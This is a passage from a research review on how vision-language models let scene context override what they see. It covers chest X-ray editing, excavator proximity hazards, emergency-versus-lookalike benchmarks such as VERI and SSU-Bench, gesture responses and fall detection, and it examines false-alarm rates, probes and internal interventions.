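Gurram and colleagues suggest that an image with the lesion erased discourages a model from basing its answer on the context but gives it no new example of what a lesion looks like. They have not tested this explanation.

### Adding disease to X-rays

RoentMod makes the opposite edit, adding a disease to a real chest X-ray. Cooke, Jung and colleagues (*RoentMod*, 2025) built it from two existing image models. A radiologist and a radiology resident judged 93 per cent of 800 edited X-rays realistic. For six of the eight conditions, they found the requested disease in 89 to 99 per cent of the images. They saw no real X-rays for comparison, which may have made their ratings too generous.

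Cooke and colleagues used the edits to test four image-reading models, which predict the probability of several diseases at once. Adding one disease to a normal X-ray also raised the predicted probability of the others. They conclude that the models treat any disease as a sign of others.

Part of the rise may be correct, because the editor often added more than the researchers requested. An enlarged heart appeared in 92 per cent of the X-rays in which the editor was supposed to add only fluid in the lungs, and in 35 to 50 per cent of those edited to show other conditions. Heart failure often causes fluid in the lungs, so doctors would expect the first combination, but they would not expect an enlarged heart in so many of the other images.

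Training on real and edited X-rays together raised AUC by 3 to 19 per cent on images from the two collections used to develop the classifier and the editor. On outside collections, it improved results for five of the six diseases. Unlike MedScope-4B's training, this training helped with unedited images. This fits the explanation Gurram and colleagues proposed, since RoentMod supplies new examples of disease, but the two projects also used different models and types of image. The new classifier had its own shortcut, tending to underestimate a second disease when one was already present. Each edited training image was meant to show one added disease.

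### False alarms and missed disease

A false report can lead to an unnecessary biopsy or treatment, and a missed lesion delays care. False reports matter most where disease is rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 patients have a lesion, and the models do as well as they did on the images with lesions and the unedited lesion-free images. Gemini 4 Argon would find about 9 of the 10 lesions and raise about 89 false alarms. GPT-6.1 Sol would also find about 9 but raise about 306 false alarms, because it reported a finding on 30.9 per cent of the unedited lesion-free images.

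A model that raises fewer false alarms can still be unsafe. MedScope-4B, for example, missed collapsed lungs. Gurram and colleagues therefore report accuracy on images with lesions alongside every ESG. None of their tests measured the effect on patients.

Reliance on text and reliance on surroundings also require different precautions. Software can check that an image has arrived before asking for a diagnosis, which would prevent a model from diagnosing melanoma in a photograph that failed to upload, but this check can't detect an answer based on the wrong part of a real image. Follow-up scans could be especially prone to this error, because a lesion may be gone while a scar, a surgical clip or a drain remains. A model that reports disease from these signs could lead to more tests for a recovered patient.

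## Construction workers near and far from an excavator

A person's body often doesn't show whether they are in danger. A worker two metres behind an excavator may look exactly like one fifty metres away, so a model has to use the worker's position relative to the machine to answer correctly. The worker is the subject here and the excavator is scene context. A context override occurs when the model answers "in danger" just because an excavator is present, although the worker is visibly out of its reach.

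Excavators endanger people on the ground because the boom, bucket and upper body sweep through a wide area and the operator's view is restricted. According to official US figures cited by Zhou, 1,034 construction workers died at work in 2024. Transport and contact incidents, which include being struck by vehicles, machines and objects, caused 39 per cent of these deaths. A camera that reliably warned of such accidents would be valuable, but in an earlier test that Zhou reviews, two general models judged whether sites were safe with only 53 and 48 per cent accuracy.

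### Three explanations for a false alarm

Suppose a model answers "hazard" for a worker who is well clear of the machine. Zhou considers three possible causes, which call for different remedies:

| Explanation | What researchers should find inside the model | What the answers should look like | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not seen: the model fails to recognise the worker or the excavator | Weak traces of one or both | Mostly missed hazards | Better vision encoder or sharper images |
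| Relation not encoded: the model recognises both but not how far apart they are | No trace of the worker's position relative to the machine | No consistent change when the worker moves | Training on spatial relations |
| Encoded but outweighed: the model represents the distance, but the presence of both counts for more | Clear traces of all three | A change in the right direction that is too small to alter the verdict | More weight on the distance |

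A benchmark score can't distinguish between these explanations because all of them produce the same wrong answer.

### One worker in two places

Zhou started with 723 site photographs showing both a worker and an excavator, and ended with 355 scenes, each in three versions. One version has no worker. In the other two, the same cut-out worker stands either near the excavator or far from it. This state swap changes the worker's distance from the excavator but not the appearance of the worker or the surroundings.

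Zhou measured that distance between the centres of the worker's and excavator's boxes and divided it by the square root of the area of the excavator's box, so a value of 1 is about the excavator's size in the picture. The median was 0.79 for the near versions and 2.23 for the far ones, and the greatest distance was 20.6.

Zhou tested two open models, Qwen2.5-VL with 7 billion parameters and InternVL3.5 with 8 billion. Zhou asked each model whether the visible worker was inside the excavator's operating zone, or close enough to it to be at risk, and the model had to answer HAZARD or SAFE.

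| Version of the scene | Correct answer | Qwen answers "hazard" | InternVL answers "hazard" |
|---|---|---|---|
| No worker | Safe | 11.0% | 100% |
| Worker far away | Safe | 76.1% | 100% |
| Worker near | Hazard | 84.8% | 100% |

Zhou also classified Qwen's answers by their probabilities instead of the text it wrote, and the results were almost the same. Qwen answered "hazard" for 74.1 per cent of far workers and 84.5 per cent of near workers. It was right about both positions in only 47 of the 355 scenes and answered "hazard" for both in 253. Greater distance made little difference. In the quarter of scenes with the most distant workers, Qwen still answered "hazard" 66.3 per cent of the time.

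The worker's position had some effect on both models. Qwen gave "hazard" a higher probability for the near version in 78.6 per cent of the scenes. InternVL's score was higher for the near version in 73.2 per cent, even though its answer never changed.

### Splitting the hazard score

The score S is the log-odds of "hazard" against "safe", so the model answers "hazard" when S is above zero. Zhou writes it as a sum:

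S = b + Δr + ε

Here r is 0 for a far worker and 1 for a near one. The offset b is the average score of the far pictures, and Δ is the average increase when the worker moves near. The term ε is how much an individual picture's score differs from the average for its group, near or far.

A far picture gets the right answer only if b + ε is below zero, and a near picture only if b + Δ + ε is above zero. A model can therefore be right about both positions in a typical scene only if b is negative and Δ is large enough to outweigh it. Zhou summarises the balance in a *prior dominance index*:

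index = b ÷ Δ

A model judges the typical scene correctly when the index is between −1 and 0. At −0.5, the threshold lies midway between the far and near averages. If the index is positive, the typical far worker triggers an alarm, and at 1, the offset equals the entire effect of the worker's position. Qwen's index was 1.1 (0.68 ÷ 0.62) and InternVL's was 7.8 (8.03 ÷ 1.03).

The pictures without a worker show the source of the offset. For these comparisons, Zhou used a margin based on the first token of each answer word. For Qwen, this margin is almost identical to S.

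| Average margin | Qwen | InternVL |
|---|---|---|
| No worker | −0.79 | 4.77 |
| Increase when a worker appears far away | 1.48 | 3.26 |
| Further increase when the worker moves near | 0.62 | 1.03 |
| Worker near | 1.31 | 9.06 |

For Qwen, the odds of "hazard" are about 0.45 to 1 with no worker, 2 to 1 with a distant worker and 3.7 to 1 with a near one. Adding a distant worker multiplies the odds by 4.4, which makes "hazard" the more likely answer for a typical picture. Moving the worker into the danger zone multiplies the odds by only 1.9.

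InternVL favours "hazard" by odds of more than 100 to 1 even when the question is about a worker and the picture contains none. On unedited photographs, it answered "hazard" 92 per cent of the time when there was an excavator but no worker, and 52 per cent of the time when there was a worker but no excavator.

Zhou also divides the first increase by the second, which gives 2.4 for Qwen and 3.2 for InternVL, and treats a ratio above 1 as a sign of override. The ratio alone can mislead. A model with average margins of −10, −3 and +3 for the three versions would have a ratio of 7 to 6, yet it would answer all three versions of a typical scene correctly. A worker's appearance should raise the score, because nobody can be struck in an empty scene. The error is that the score rises past zero, which the index detects but the ratio does not.

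Qwen's scores start too high, and subtracting a constant from each would correct that offset, but it wouldn't make them better at separating near pictures from far ones. The AUROC (called AUC in the X-ray studies) measures that separation and doesn't change when a constant is subtracted. Qwen's AUROC was only 0.681, where guessing would give 0.5. Its scores respond too weakly to the worker's position compared with how much they vary from scene to scene.

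### Reading the worker's position inside the models

Zhou trained probes to test whether the models represented the worker's position at all. Probes are simple classifiers, the same kind that detected the fifth leg in pictures of altered animals. At each layer, Zhou averaged a model's internal numbers over all tokens and trained a probe to predict "near" or "far" from the averages.

Zhou divided the scenes into five groups, keeping both pictures of each scene in the same group, then trained each probe on four groups and tested it on the fifth. Memorising scenes would therefore not help a probe; to do well, it had to find a pattern that also held in new scenes.

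| Near or far worker | AUROC of the model's answer score | AUROC of the probe |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.68 | 0.82 |
| InternVL | 0.63 | 0.91 |

In Qwen, the probes reached about 0.70 in the vision encoder, rose to 0.82 at layer 21 of 28 in the language model, and then declined. They would have stayed near 0.5 if the model's internal numbers contained nothing related to the worker's position. Qwen therefore encodes the position, and a simple formula can read it from those numbers more accurately than the model's own answers reflect it. Better encoding doesn't guarantee better judgment, since InternVL encodes the position better than Qwen does but gives worse answers.

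The probes may not have detected exactly what their labels describe. Software chose the far positions for their distance from the excavator, so far workers may often have stood close to the edge of the picture. A probe that learned to detect figures near the edge would also score well on new scenes. Zhou addresses a related worry, that the probes detected how high in the picture the worker stood, by noting that the near and far positions lay on roughly the same strip of ground.

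The first explanation, that the models don't detect the worker or the machine, is also poorly supported. Probes for the presence of a worker or an excavator were almost perfect in Qwen. When Zhou asked Qwen directly, it confirmed the excavator in 98.2 per cent of the pictures. It confirmed the worker in only 61.7 per cent of the pictures, and in 54.6 per cent of the far ones. Many of the pasted workers were small, even after Zhou enlarged the ones that were hardest to identify.

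Zhou argues that failing to see a worker removes the reason for an alarm, so it can't explain false alarms. Qwen's results support this. If Qwen had raised an alarm in every far picture where it confirmed the worker, and in 11 per cent of the others, as in the empty scenes, the total would have been about 60 per cent, well below the observed 76. The worker must therefore have affected the verdict in many pictures where Qwen said there was none. The workers' small size in the pictures could still have weakened the effect of distance, since Qwen confirmed near workers more often than far ones.

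Zhou then sorted Qwen's 263 false alarms by the first probe that failed. In 22 cases a probe missed the worker or the machine, and in 47 the position probe was wrong. In the remaining 194, the probes correctly found both objects and the distance between them, but the model still answered "hazard". These counts depend on the probes' accuracy, so they are only a rough guide to individual pictures.

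### Why readable information may have no effect

A probe may detect a pattern that no later step in the model uses. *What do your logits know?* (2026) describes this as the difference between the availability of information and its causal use. In *All the Facts, Still the Wrong Answer* (2026), probes identified which items belonged to the correct solution of a task more accurately than they predicted whether the model would solve it.

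Other recent studies of spatial judgments found the same gap. According to *Seeing Depth but Choosing Cues in Vision-Language Models* (2026), probes could often decode which of two objects was closer from two models' representations of them, but the models could still answer incorrectly. Wang and Xu studied ten models in *Knowing Isn't Always Saying* (2026) and found that spatial information began to influence the answer only in the middle to deep layers. Even there, it could raise the score of the right word without making it the top choice. Qwen's scores for the two workers follow this pattern, rising with proximity while the answer stays the same.

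Testing whether a model uses information in its internal states requires an intervention, in which researchers change those states and check whether the answer changes. *From Perception to Integration* (2026) replaced a model's internal states with states from other pictures. In some late layers, a probe could still read the relevant information, but replacing the states no longer changed the answers more than a control replacement did.

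Zhou swapped Qwen's internal states between the near and far versions of each scene, one layer at a time, at the last position of the prompt. Without the swap, near pictures scored on average about 0.55 higher than far ones. A swap that transferred the whole difference would reverse this gap to −0.55, a change of −1.1. Swapping the states at layer 26 changed the gap by −1.15.

By that layer, the last position holds all the information about the worker's distance that will affect the answer. But an exchange so close to the end can't show which earlier step gave the evidence too little weight. The same limit applies to the experiments on altered animals by a different team, Zhou and colleagues.

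### Failed attempts to remove the bias

If a particular component caused the false alarms, switching it off should stop the model from flagging the far workers, while it still flags the near ones. Zhou looked for such a component in several ways.

Attention heads are the parts of a layer that let one position gather information from others, and Qwen's language model has 784 of them. Zhou switched off the eight whose attention to the image differed most between near and far pictures. The gap between near and far scores shrank by about 11 per cent, but the far scores did not change, so these heads carry some of the information about distance but none of the bias.

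A second search targeted the heads most closely associated with false alarms. Removing them raised specificity by 14.9 percentage points but lowered sensitivity by 10.1. Raising the score threshold for an alarm would have had the same result without changing the model. After Zhou excluded heads that also carried information about distance, removing the best remaining group lowered specificity by 5.6 points. In 101 tests on individual neurons, specificity never changed by more than about 5 points.

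Zhou also tried *steering*, which adds a fixed pattern of numbers to the model's internal state while it processes a picture. The pattern came from the average difference between far pictures that Qwen had wrongly flagged and those it had cleared. A probe could separate the two groups fairly well (AUROC 0.795), but steering against the pattern raised specificity by only 0.3 points. This is another case where a probe can detect information that hardly affects the answer.

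Zhou concludes that the bias is spread through the network. But information may take another route when researchers block the first, so these failures don't rule out a single source.

The wording of the question had clearer effects. Zhou blanked out groups of words by setting their internal numbers to zero. Blanking out "visible worker" raised alarms for far workers from 88.2 to 98.6 per cent in this version of the test. When Zhou blanked out all the words describing the task, the difference between near and far scores almost disappeared and the model defaulted to "hazard". The description therefore helps Qwen take distance into account.

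Zhou infers that rewording is unlikely to remove the bias, but these tests only deleted words. They did not include a question with a different framing, such as asking whether the worker is clear of the machine. The first thing the original wording mentions is the risk of being struck, which may itself make an alarm more likely.

### Making the verdict depend on distance

One intervention did improve Qwen's judgment. Zhou first searched for a pattern in the model's internal numbers that predicted high hazard scores for far workers but was largely unrelated to distance. Zhou then steered the model away from "hazard" only when the position probe gave less than a 25 per cent probability that the worker was near.

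At the strongest of four settings, specificity rose from 0.217 to 0.575, while sensitivity fell from 0.856 to 0.775. Simply requiring a higher score for an alarm gives a specificity of 0.355 at the same sensitivity, so the gate adds about 22 points. Steering every picture without the gate did little better than raising the threshold, which shows that the improvement came from using the encoded distance.

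The fix is only partial. It raised the average of sensitivity and specificity to 0.675, compared with 0.648 for the best possible threshold, but ignoring Qwen's answer and using the position probe alone gives 0.75. None of the settings Zhou tried changed any of InternVL's answers, because its offset was too large.

The method also requires access to the model's internal numbers and a probe trained on labelled pictures. A site manager who uses a commercial model through an app has neither.

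### Unedited photographs

The most important check used ordinary site photographs that people had labelled. Zhou took all 70 photographs in the collection showing a worker standing inside an excavator's operating radius, and 70 showing both a worker and an excavator but no worker standing inside that radius.

Qwen flagged 65 of the 70 violations, a sensitivity of 92.9 per cent, but cleared only 8 of the 70 safe photographs, a specificity of 11.4 per cent. Its AUROC was 0.557, barely better than guessing. Editing therefore did not cause the false alarms. Qwen did better on 50 photographs that Zhou had selected because the worker was especially far from the excavator, clearing about half of them. Qwen probably has the most difficulty with sites where people work just outside the danger zone.

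These photographs supported the explanation for the false alarms less well than the finding itself. The position probe scored 0.52 on them, down from 0.82 on the edited pictures. Zhou suggests that the probe was trained on scenes with one upright, fully visible worker and did not generalize to several workers, unusual viewpoints and people half hidden behind machinery. The labels for the photographs also came from people judging the operating radius on the ground, whereas those for the edited pictures came from distances measured in the flat image.

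The probe's failure is the main weakness of the study because it leaves two possibilities open. Qwen may encode the distance in ordinary photographs in a form that this probe can't read, and then let other information outweigh it, as before. Or it may not encode the distance reliably there, which would be the second explanation in Zhou's table rather than the third. An answer score close to chance is compatible with both. Training a new probe on ordinary photographs could help to decide between them, but the collection's 70 violations are few for that purpose.

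The gated fix relies on the same probe, so there is no reason to expect it to work on ordinary photographs, and Zhou does not report testing it on them.

Another probe, trained to recognise hazardous scenes in general, scored 0.793 on these photographs. Zhou takes this as evidence that Qwen represents whether a place looks dangerous more robustly than it represents distance. The figure may be too high, because the test used all 70 violations in the collection, and the paper describes a smaller set of photographs for training probes that included 50 of them.

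These effects were measured in only two models, both fairly small and released in 2025, so their sizes may not apply to the leading models of late 2026. Newer models still have trouble with space, however. *CueClash* (2026) found that frontier models rely heavily on where things appear in the flat image when they judge three-dimensional relations. In two small Qwen3-VL models, a probe explained 86 per cent of the variation in depth at the point where visual information enters the language model, but the maps that the models drew lost much of this depth information. In a photograph of a building site, a worker far behind an excavator can appear right beside it.

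### Alarms on real sites

The collection contains 654 photographs with a worker and an excavator but no violation of the rule, and 70 with a violation, which is 9.7 per cent of the total. If Qwen performed on all of these photographs as it did on the sample, it would raise about 644 alarms, of which 65 (10.1 per cent) would be correct. A supervisor would therefore learn almost nothing from an alarm beyond the presence of a worker and an excavator.

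A safety system should raise an alarm even when danger is fairly unlikely, because a missed hazard can kill someone and a false alarm wastes only a few seconds. This is a reason to set a low threshold, but a low threshold is useful only if the model's scores separate dangerous scenes from safe ones. Caution therefore doesn't justify an alarm that sounds whenever anyone works near a machine, whether or not they are in danger.

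Ruff and Frederick (2007), in *Development and Testing of a Tag-based Backup Warning System for Construction Equipment*, equipped a road crew with electronic tags that set off an alarm when a worker came within about 4.6 metres of the back of a reversing machine. They called an alarm false if no tagged worker was in the zone, and a nuisance alarm if the system correctly detected a worker who was not in the machine's path. Most of Qwen's errors on far workers are nuisance alarms in this sense.

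In 30 hours on a road grader, the tags produced 112 alarms, of which 55 were true, 54 were nuisance alarms and 3 were false. The grader's operator did not find the nuisance alarms annoying at about two an hour. About half of the alarms were justified, compared with an estimated tenth of Qwen's, although the two figures are not strictly comparable because the first is based on events on a working site and the second on photographs. Ruff and Frederick warn that people eventually ignore alarms that don't usually mean danger.

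An alarm may be unnecessary even if it measures distance perfectly. In *Incorporating Worker Awareness in the Generation of Hazard Proximity Warnings*, Chan, Louis and Albert point out that existing systems also warn workers who already know about the machine. Such warnings distract workers and lead some to disable the system, so the researchers take the worker's field of view into account. A vision-language model would need to judge both where the worker is standing and where they are looking.

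Ignored alarms are especially dangerous where people are already used to the risk. In *How AI could reduce struck-bys in road work zones*, Obando (2026) reports about 1,800 deaths from struck-by incidents between 2011 and 2021 and notes that road workers may become desensitised to hazards that surround them all day.

The opposite mistake is to trust the system when it gives no warning. Waleed Umer of Northumbria University told CNBC that heavy reliance on AI can create a false sense of security, according to 凤凰网's *AI进工地* (2026), a Chinese report on AI at building sites. On the same assumptions as before, Qwen would give no warning for about 80 of the 724 photographs, and 5 of those would show a worker in the danger zone. That is about 6 per cent, not much lower than the 9.7 per cent in the collection as a whole. Umer also objected that many studies measure what a model can detect, as Zhou's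 study does, rather than whether it prevents injuries.

Zhou recommends that developers test hazard detectors on safe pictures that contain both the worker and the machine. If many of the safe pictures lack one of them, a model can score well just by detecting whether both are present. On site, a separate program could measure the distance between them and allow an alarm only when the worker is close enough. Earlier computer vision systems worked in roughly this way, detecting each object, estimating a distance and applying a fixed rule. They need a threshold calibrated for each camera's position, the kind of manual work that vision-language models were supposed to replace.

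## Emergencies and safe scenes that look like them

A model used to detect emergencies has to tell a mannequin in a CPR class from a person who needs CPR. *Better Safe Than Sorry?* (Choi, Lee and Song, 2025) tested this with VERI, a set of 100 image pairs. One image in each pair shows an emergency and the other shows a safe scene that resembles it. The pairs cover accidents and unsafe behaviour (35), medical emergencies (33) and natural disasters (32).

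GPT-4o generated the images. Three people then revised each pair until they all agreed that the emergency clearly required help, that the safe scene was clearly harmless, and that the two looked alike. This took more than five rounds per pair on average. Unlike Zhou's near and far versions of a construction site, the two images can differ in many details, so it's unclear which detail caused a wrong answer.

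### False alarms in VERI

Seventeen models answered the question "Does the situation in this image appear dangerous or safe?" They correctly identified 70 to 100 per cent of the dangerous images (recall), but only 51 to 72 per cent of their "dangerous" answers were correct (precision). They called 31 to 96 per cent of the safe images dangerous, and all 17 got the same seven safe images wrong.

For three commercial models, the text of the paper gives lower false positive rates than its own results table implies: 38 per cent for GPT-4o, 39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 42 for Claude 4 Sonnet. VERI has 100 emergencies and 100 safe images, so the rates follow from recall and precision. For GPT-4o, with a recall of 0.980 and a precision of 0.645:

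correct alarms = 0.980 × 100 = 98

all alarms = 98 ÷ 0.645 ≈ 152

false alarms = 152 − 98 = 54

GPT-4o therefore called about 54 per cent of the safe images dangerous. The same calculation gives about 55 per cent for Gemini and 66 per cent for Claude. The error counts in the supplement to *Better Safe Than Sorry?* confirm this, listing 54, 54 and 66 false alarms respectively. Claude's 42 per cent is the share of its alarms that were false (1 − 0.580), so the text may confuse two measures. However, that share is about 36 per cent for the other two models, which doesn't quite match the text either.

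| Model | Emergencies called dangerous | Safe images called dangerous | Average of sensitivity and specificity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL, 3 billion parameters | 100% | 96% | 52% |
| Qwen2.5-VL, 72 billion parameters | 90% | 48% | 71% |
| InternVL3, 8 billion parameters | 80% | 31% | 74.5% |
| GPT-4o | 98% | 54% | 72% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 97% | 54% | 71.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 91% | 66% | 62.5% |

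The smallest Qwen model found every emergency because it called almost everything dangerous. False alarms in the Qwen family fell as model size increased, from 96 to 71, 62 and 48. In the InternVL3 family, the middle-sized model had the fewest. Calculated from the supplement's counts, the false-alarm rate across all 17 models was 66 per cent for safe images in the accident and disaster pairs and 50 per cent for those in the medical pairs.

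These rates would not apply to a home camera. Emergencies are far rarer in homes than in VERI, so a much smaller share of alarms would be correct. But most harmless moments at home also look less like emergencies than VERI's safe images do.

Choi and colleagues also collected 25 pairs of real photographs and tested four of the models on them. GPT-4o raised false alarms on 11 of the 25 safe photographs, the largest Qwen model on 12, Pixtral-Large on 13 and Claude on 19, as calculated from their recall and precision. No model missed more than three emergencies. The use of generated images therefore doesn't fully explain the false alarms, but only one of the 25 pairs is medical.

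### Cautious prompts and thresholds

Choi and colleagues then told four models to answer "dangerous" only if there was "a clear and immediate risk requiring action". Precision rose for all four and recall fell, so the models raised fewer false alarms but missed more emergencies.

They also varied the probability at which a model's answer counts as "dangerous". At the best thresholds, missed emergencies outnumbered false alarms for both models, although they concluded that false alarms remain dominant. InternVL3 had a precision of about 0.78 and a recall of about 0.63, which works out to roughly 18 false alarms and 37 missed emergencies. Phi-3.5-Vision, a small Microsoft model, had about 24 false alarms and 29 missed emergencies. Changing the threshold can therefore reverse the bias towards danger, but both models still got more than 50 of the 200 images wrong.

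### Which false alarms are context overrides

Only some of VERI's safe images could lead to a context override.

| Safe image | What shows that it is safe | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| CPR practice on a mannequin | The body on the floor is plastic | Possible context override, if the rescuer's actions outweigh the visible plastic |
| Stage make-up that looks like an injury | The make-up itself, or the theatre around it | Misread subject, or too little use of context |
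| Ketchup that looks like blood | The ketchup itself, or the food around it | Misread subject, or too little use of context |
| Thunderstorm on a drive-in cinema screen | The edges of the screen | Too little use of context |
| Flood on a poster | The edges of the poster and the pedestrian looking at it | Too little use of context |
| Magician with a card in his mouth | The whole picture | Invented risk |
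| Farmer harvesting carrots | The whole picture | Invented risk |

To judge the screen and the poster correctly, a model has to use the scene. If it looked only at the storm or the flood, it would be right to answer "dangerous", but the surroundings show that there is no threat. In the last two rows, nothing in the picture suggests an emergency. One LLaVA model still warned that the soil might collapse and bury the farmer, and that the magician might injure himself if he bit down on a sharp card. The question may encourage such answers, since almost any activity carries some risk and the only options were "dangerous" and "safe".

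Choi and colleagues sorted the false alarms differently. They found that in 88 to 98 per cent of each model's false alarms, the model had identified the contents of the picture correctly but exaggerated the risk. They call this "contextual overinterpretation", which sounds like context override but also covers the carrots. The remaining errors are misperceptions, such as taking a mannequin for a person. The boundary between the two categories is uncertain. In the supplement, they class every false alarm in the disaster pairs as an exaggerated risk, but in the paper they treat the storm on the screen and the flood on the poster, which look like disaster pairs, as misperceptions. The paper also attributes the errors on the seven images that fooled every model mostly to misperception.

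Another possible cause is that the safe images are unusual. Indukuri, Eskandari and colleagues (2026), in *Hazard or Anomaly?*, asked models to judge separately whether a scene was hazardous and whether it was unusual, and found that they often mistook unusual scenes for hazardous ones. That could explain the magician example, but not the farmer example.

The mannequin would be the best case for properly testing context override. If a model recognised that the body was plastic when it was shown on a plain grey background, but still called the full scene an emergency, the rescuer's actions would probably be the cause of the mistake.

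### Adding sound and speech

If models lack the context that makes a scene safe, more context should reduce false alarms. *MCBench* (Luong, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 1,196 scenarios, each with an image, a sound clip and a written remark. The scenarios form safe and unsafe pairs that differ in only one or two conditions. Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged 78.6 per cent of the safe scenarios about physical harm and 80.6 per cent of the unsafe ones. It did much worse on social harm, recognising only 44 per cent of the unsafe scenarios.

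The researchers then gave the models a written list of the conditions that determined the correct answer, so they no longer had to identify them from the picture and sound. Gemini's accuracy on unsafe scenarios rose from 70.7 to 99.8 per cent, and two small Qwen models also reached about 98 per cent. But accuracy on safe scenarios fell by 17 percentage points for Gemini and by 37 and 46 for the Qwen models. In one safe driving scenario, the models took a phone notification as proof that the driver was using the phone, despite other conditions indicating that the scene was safe.

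Perception therefore can't be the only problem. Part of the drop may come from the format, because a list of safety-relevant conditions could itself suggest that something is wrong.

### Hazards that models see but judge safe

Unlike VERI's safe images, which contain something alarming, the pictures used in *Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (Dehghan Tarzjani, Azizi and colleagues, October 2026) contain nothing that looks alarming. In the study's benchmark, SSU-Bench, each image and each request is harmless alone, but some combinations are dangerous. For example, "Can I cross now?" is safe with a green light and unsafe with a red one. Other dangerous details include a crack in a helmet and a detergent pod on a child's saucer.

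The benchmark has 60 image pairs. The images in each pair are pixel-for-pixel identical except in a small region, typically 2.65 per cent of the picture. For each pair, the researchers asked for a safety verdict and, separately, asked a perception question such as "Is the traffic light red?"

| Result | Qwen2.5-VL-32B | InternVL3-8B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pairs with correct perception answers | 51 of 60 | 48 of 60 | 48 of 60 |
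| Pairs with correct safety verdicts | 28 of 60 | 15 of 60 | 23 of 60 |
| Unsafe images judged safe | 24 | 39 | 15 |
| Of these, hazard perceived | 19 | 30 | 12 |
| Safe images judged unsafe | 8 | 8 | 22 |

Models judged an unsafe image safe in 78 cases, and in 61 of those they answered the perception question about the image correctly. Qwen and InternVL3 made many more misses than false alarms, the reverse of the pattern in VERI. The two benchmarks differ in too many ways to isolate the cause, but one plausible explanation is that models respond to how alarming a picture looks overall, and a detergent pod on a saucer looks like part of a snack.

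The perception question names the hazard, so a correct answer only shows that the model can find the pod when someone asks about it. To find out what happens when nobody does, the researchers swapped internal states between the two versions, as in the tests on altered animals, but at many positions instead of only the last. They measured how much of the safe verdict returned when states from the safe version replaced those from the unsafe one:

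recovery = (P after copying − P unsafe) ÷ (P safe − P unsafe)

P is the probability that the model answers "safe". A recovery of 0 means the copied states had no effect, and 1 means they fully restored the safe verdict.

In early layers, the tokens of the edited region accounted for much of the verdict, with an average recovery of 0.34 to 0.57. The same number of random image tokens gave at most 0.02. In the middle layers, the words after the image accounted for the verdict. The last position of the input accounted for almost all of it from layer 44 of 64 onward in Qwen, layer 18 of 28 in InternVL3 and layer 26 of 48 in Gemma.

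When a model missed a hazard it could perceive, its internal state for the edited region still changed as much as in pairs it judged correctly. Most of that change did not carry over to the words, whose states shifted only 9 to 20 per cent as far as in correctly judged pairs, compared with 75 to 85 per cent when the question was about perception. Zhou could not locate such a loss in the excavator study.

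The researchers then strengthened the attention from the words to the tenth of the image tokens that would push them furthest towards "unsafe". On pairs that they had not used to choose the settings, this raised the number of correctly judged pairs from 66 to 93 out of 180 (60 for each model). It also recovered 32 of the 59 hazards that the models had perceived but failed to flag, while shifting the threshold and three other methods each recovered at most 18. Unlike shifting the threshold, strengthening attention also made the models better at separating safe images from unsafe ones. However, it requires access to a model's internals, and nearly half of the 59 hazards still went unflagged.

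### Recognising a gesture but not a call for help

*SafeGesture* (Kim, Afroogh and Jiao, 2026) separated perception from judgment in another way. It combined photographs of six hand gestures with eight written scenarios, such as a factory floor or a care home, to make 4,800 items. A model had to name the gesture and choose one of five responses: stop immediately, pay attention, get help, do nothing, or check with a person.

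GPT-4o named the gesture correctly 98.4 per cent of the time but chose the correct response only 53.3 per cent of the time. Choosing the most common correct response for each scenario, without looking at any picture, would have scored 58.3 per cent. When Kim and colleagues replaced the photograph with a written description of the correct gesture, the five models gained only 0.4 to 3.2 points. Even LLaVA-NeXT, which misread more than half of the gestures, gained 0.4.

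In the most relevant items, someone alone in a hospital ward or care home makes the sign for a phone call, with the thumb and little finger extended. The researchers labelled these 200 items as requests for help. GPT-4o chose "get help" for 98 of them and "do nothing" for the other 102. Three of the other four models did not choose "get help" for any item.

GPT-4o's accuracy was 99.7 per cent for the living room and 17.2 per cent for the care home. "Do nothing" was the correct response to every gesture in the living room, so a model that never reacted there would score 100 per cent, and the gap doesn't establish that the domestic setting reassured GPT-4o. The labels are also debatable. Someone in a care home who makes the phone sign may only want to call a relative, and Kim and colleagues did not test how often other people would agree with their labels. The labels for all 4,800 items come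 from 48 such decisions, one for each combination of gesture and scenario. The setting was described in words, so the test can't show how a visible room affects the answer.

### Falls in ordinary rooms

A scene swap could test whether vision-language models miss distress in safe-looking scenes by showing them the same injured or frightened person in a cosy room and in an alarming place. No published study appears to have done this. The closest evidence comes from tests of falls in ordinary rooms, but researchers have not compared falls across settings.

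*Asking a Multimodal LLM Whether Someone Fell* (Junca and Junca, 2026) tested Gemini 3.8 Flash on short thermal videos. Junca and Junca work for Senecta, which is developing a home monitor that uses the model. In laboratory recordings, Gemini recognised 279 of 414 staged falls (67 per cent), not counting falls from bed, which it never recognised. It raised no false alarms in 499 clips of people walking, resting, or getting up from the floor. It described 87 of the 135 missed falls as deliberate movements, such as crouching or kneeling. The actors often got up within seconds, which may have made their falls look intentional.

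In an occupied bedroom, the model recognised four of the nine visible staged falls. It reported no fall in any of the 22 clips that began after a fall, with someone already on the floor. The prompt largely explains both results. It instructed the model to report a fall only if it was "very certain" that an upright person had collapsed, which a clip starting after the fall can't show. The prompt also included a sentence stating that a person who goes out of view has not fallen, and the model applied this to people lying at the edge of the picture. Without that sentence, the model recognised all nine visible falls, but it also reported two deliberate lie-downs as falls.

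These misses are therefore poor evidence of context override. A thermal image shows a warm body and its posture but little of what makes a room look comfortable, and nobody varied the room.

*OmniFall* (Schneider, Marinov and colleagues, 2025) used ordinary video and labelled "fallen" separately from "lying", a distinction that medical professionals had said matters for finding people who can't get up. Two open models, Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, often labelled fallen people as lying. General models did about as well as specially trained ones at detecting the fall itself in videos of real accidents, but training on synthetic videos of people who stay on the ground gave much better results for the fallen state.

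A single frame may not contain enough information to distinguish an emergency from a safe scene that looks like one. Someone on a kitchen floor and someone on a bed can have the same posture, and the floor is then good evidence that something is wrong. In such cases, a model needs to give the surroundings more weight.

### Drowning, choking and abuse

There appears to be no dedicated test of whether vision-language models overlook drowning, choking or abuse because the setting is calm. VERI includes choking and the risk of drowning, but its emergencies had to be obvious to the people who checked them.

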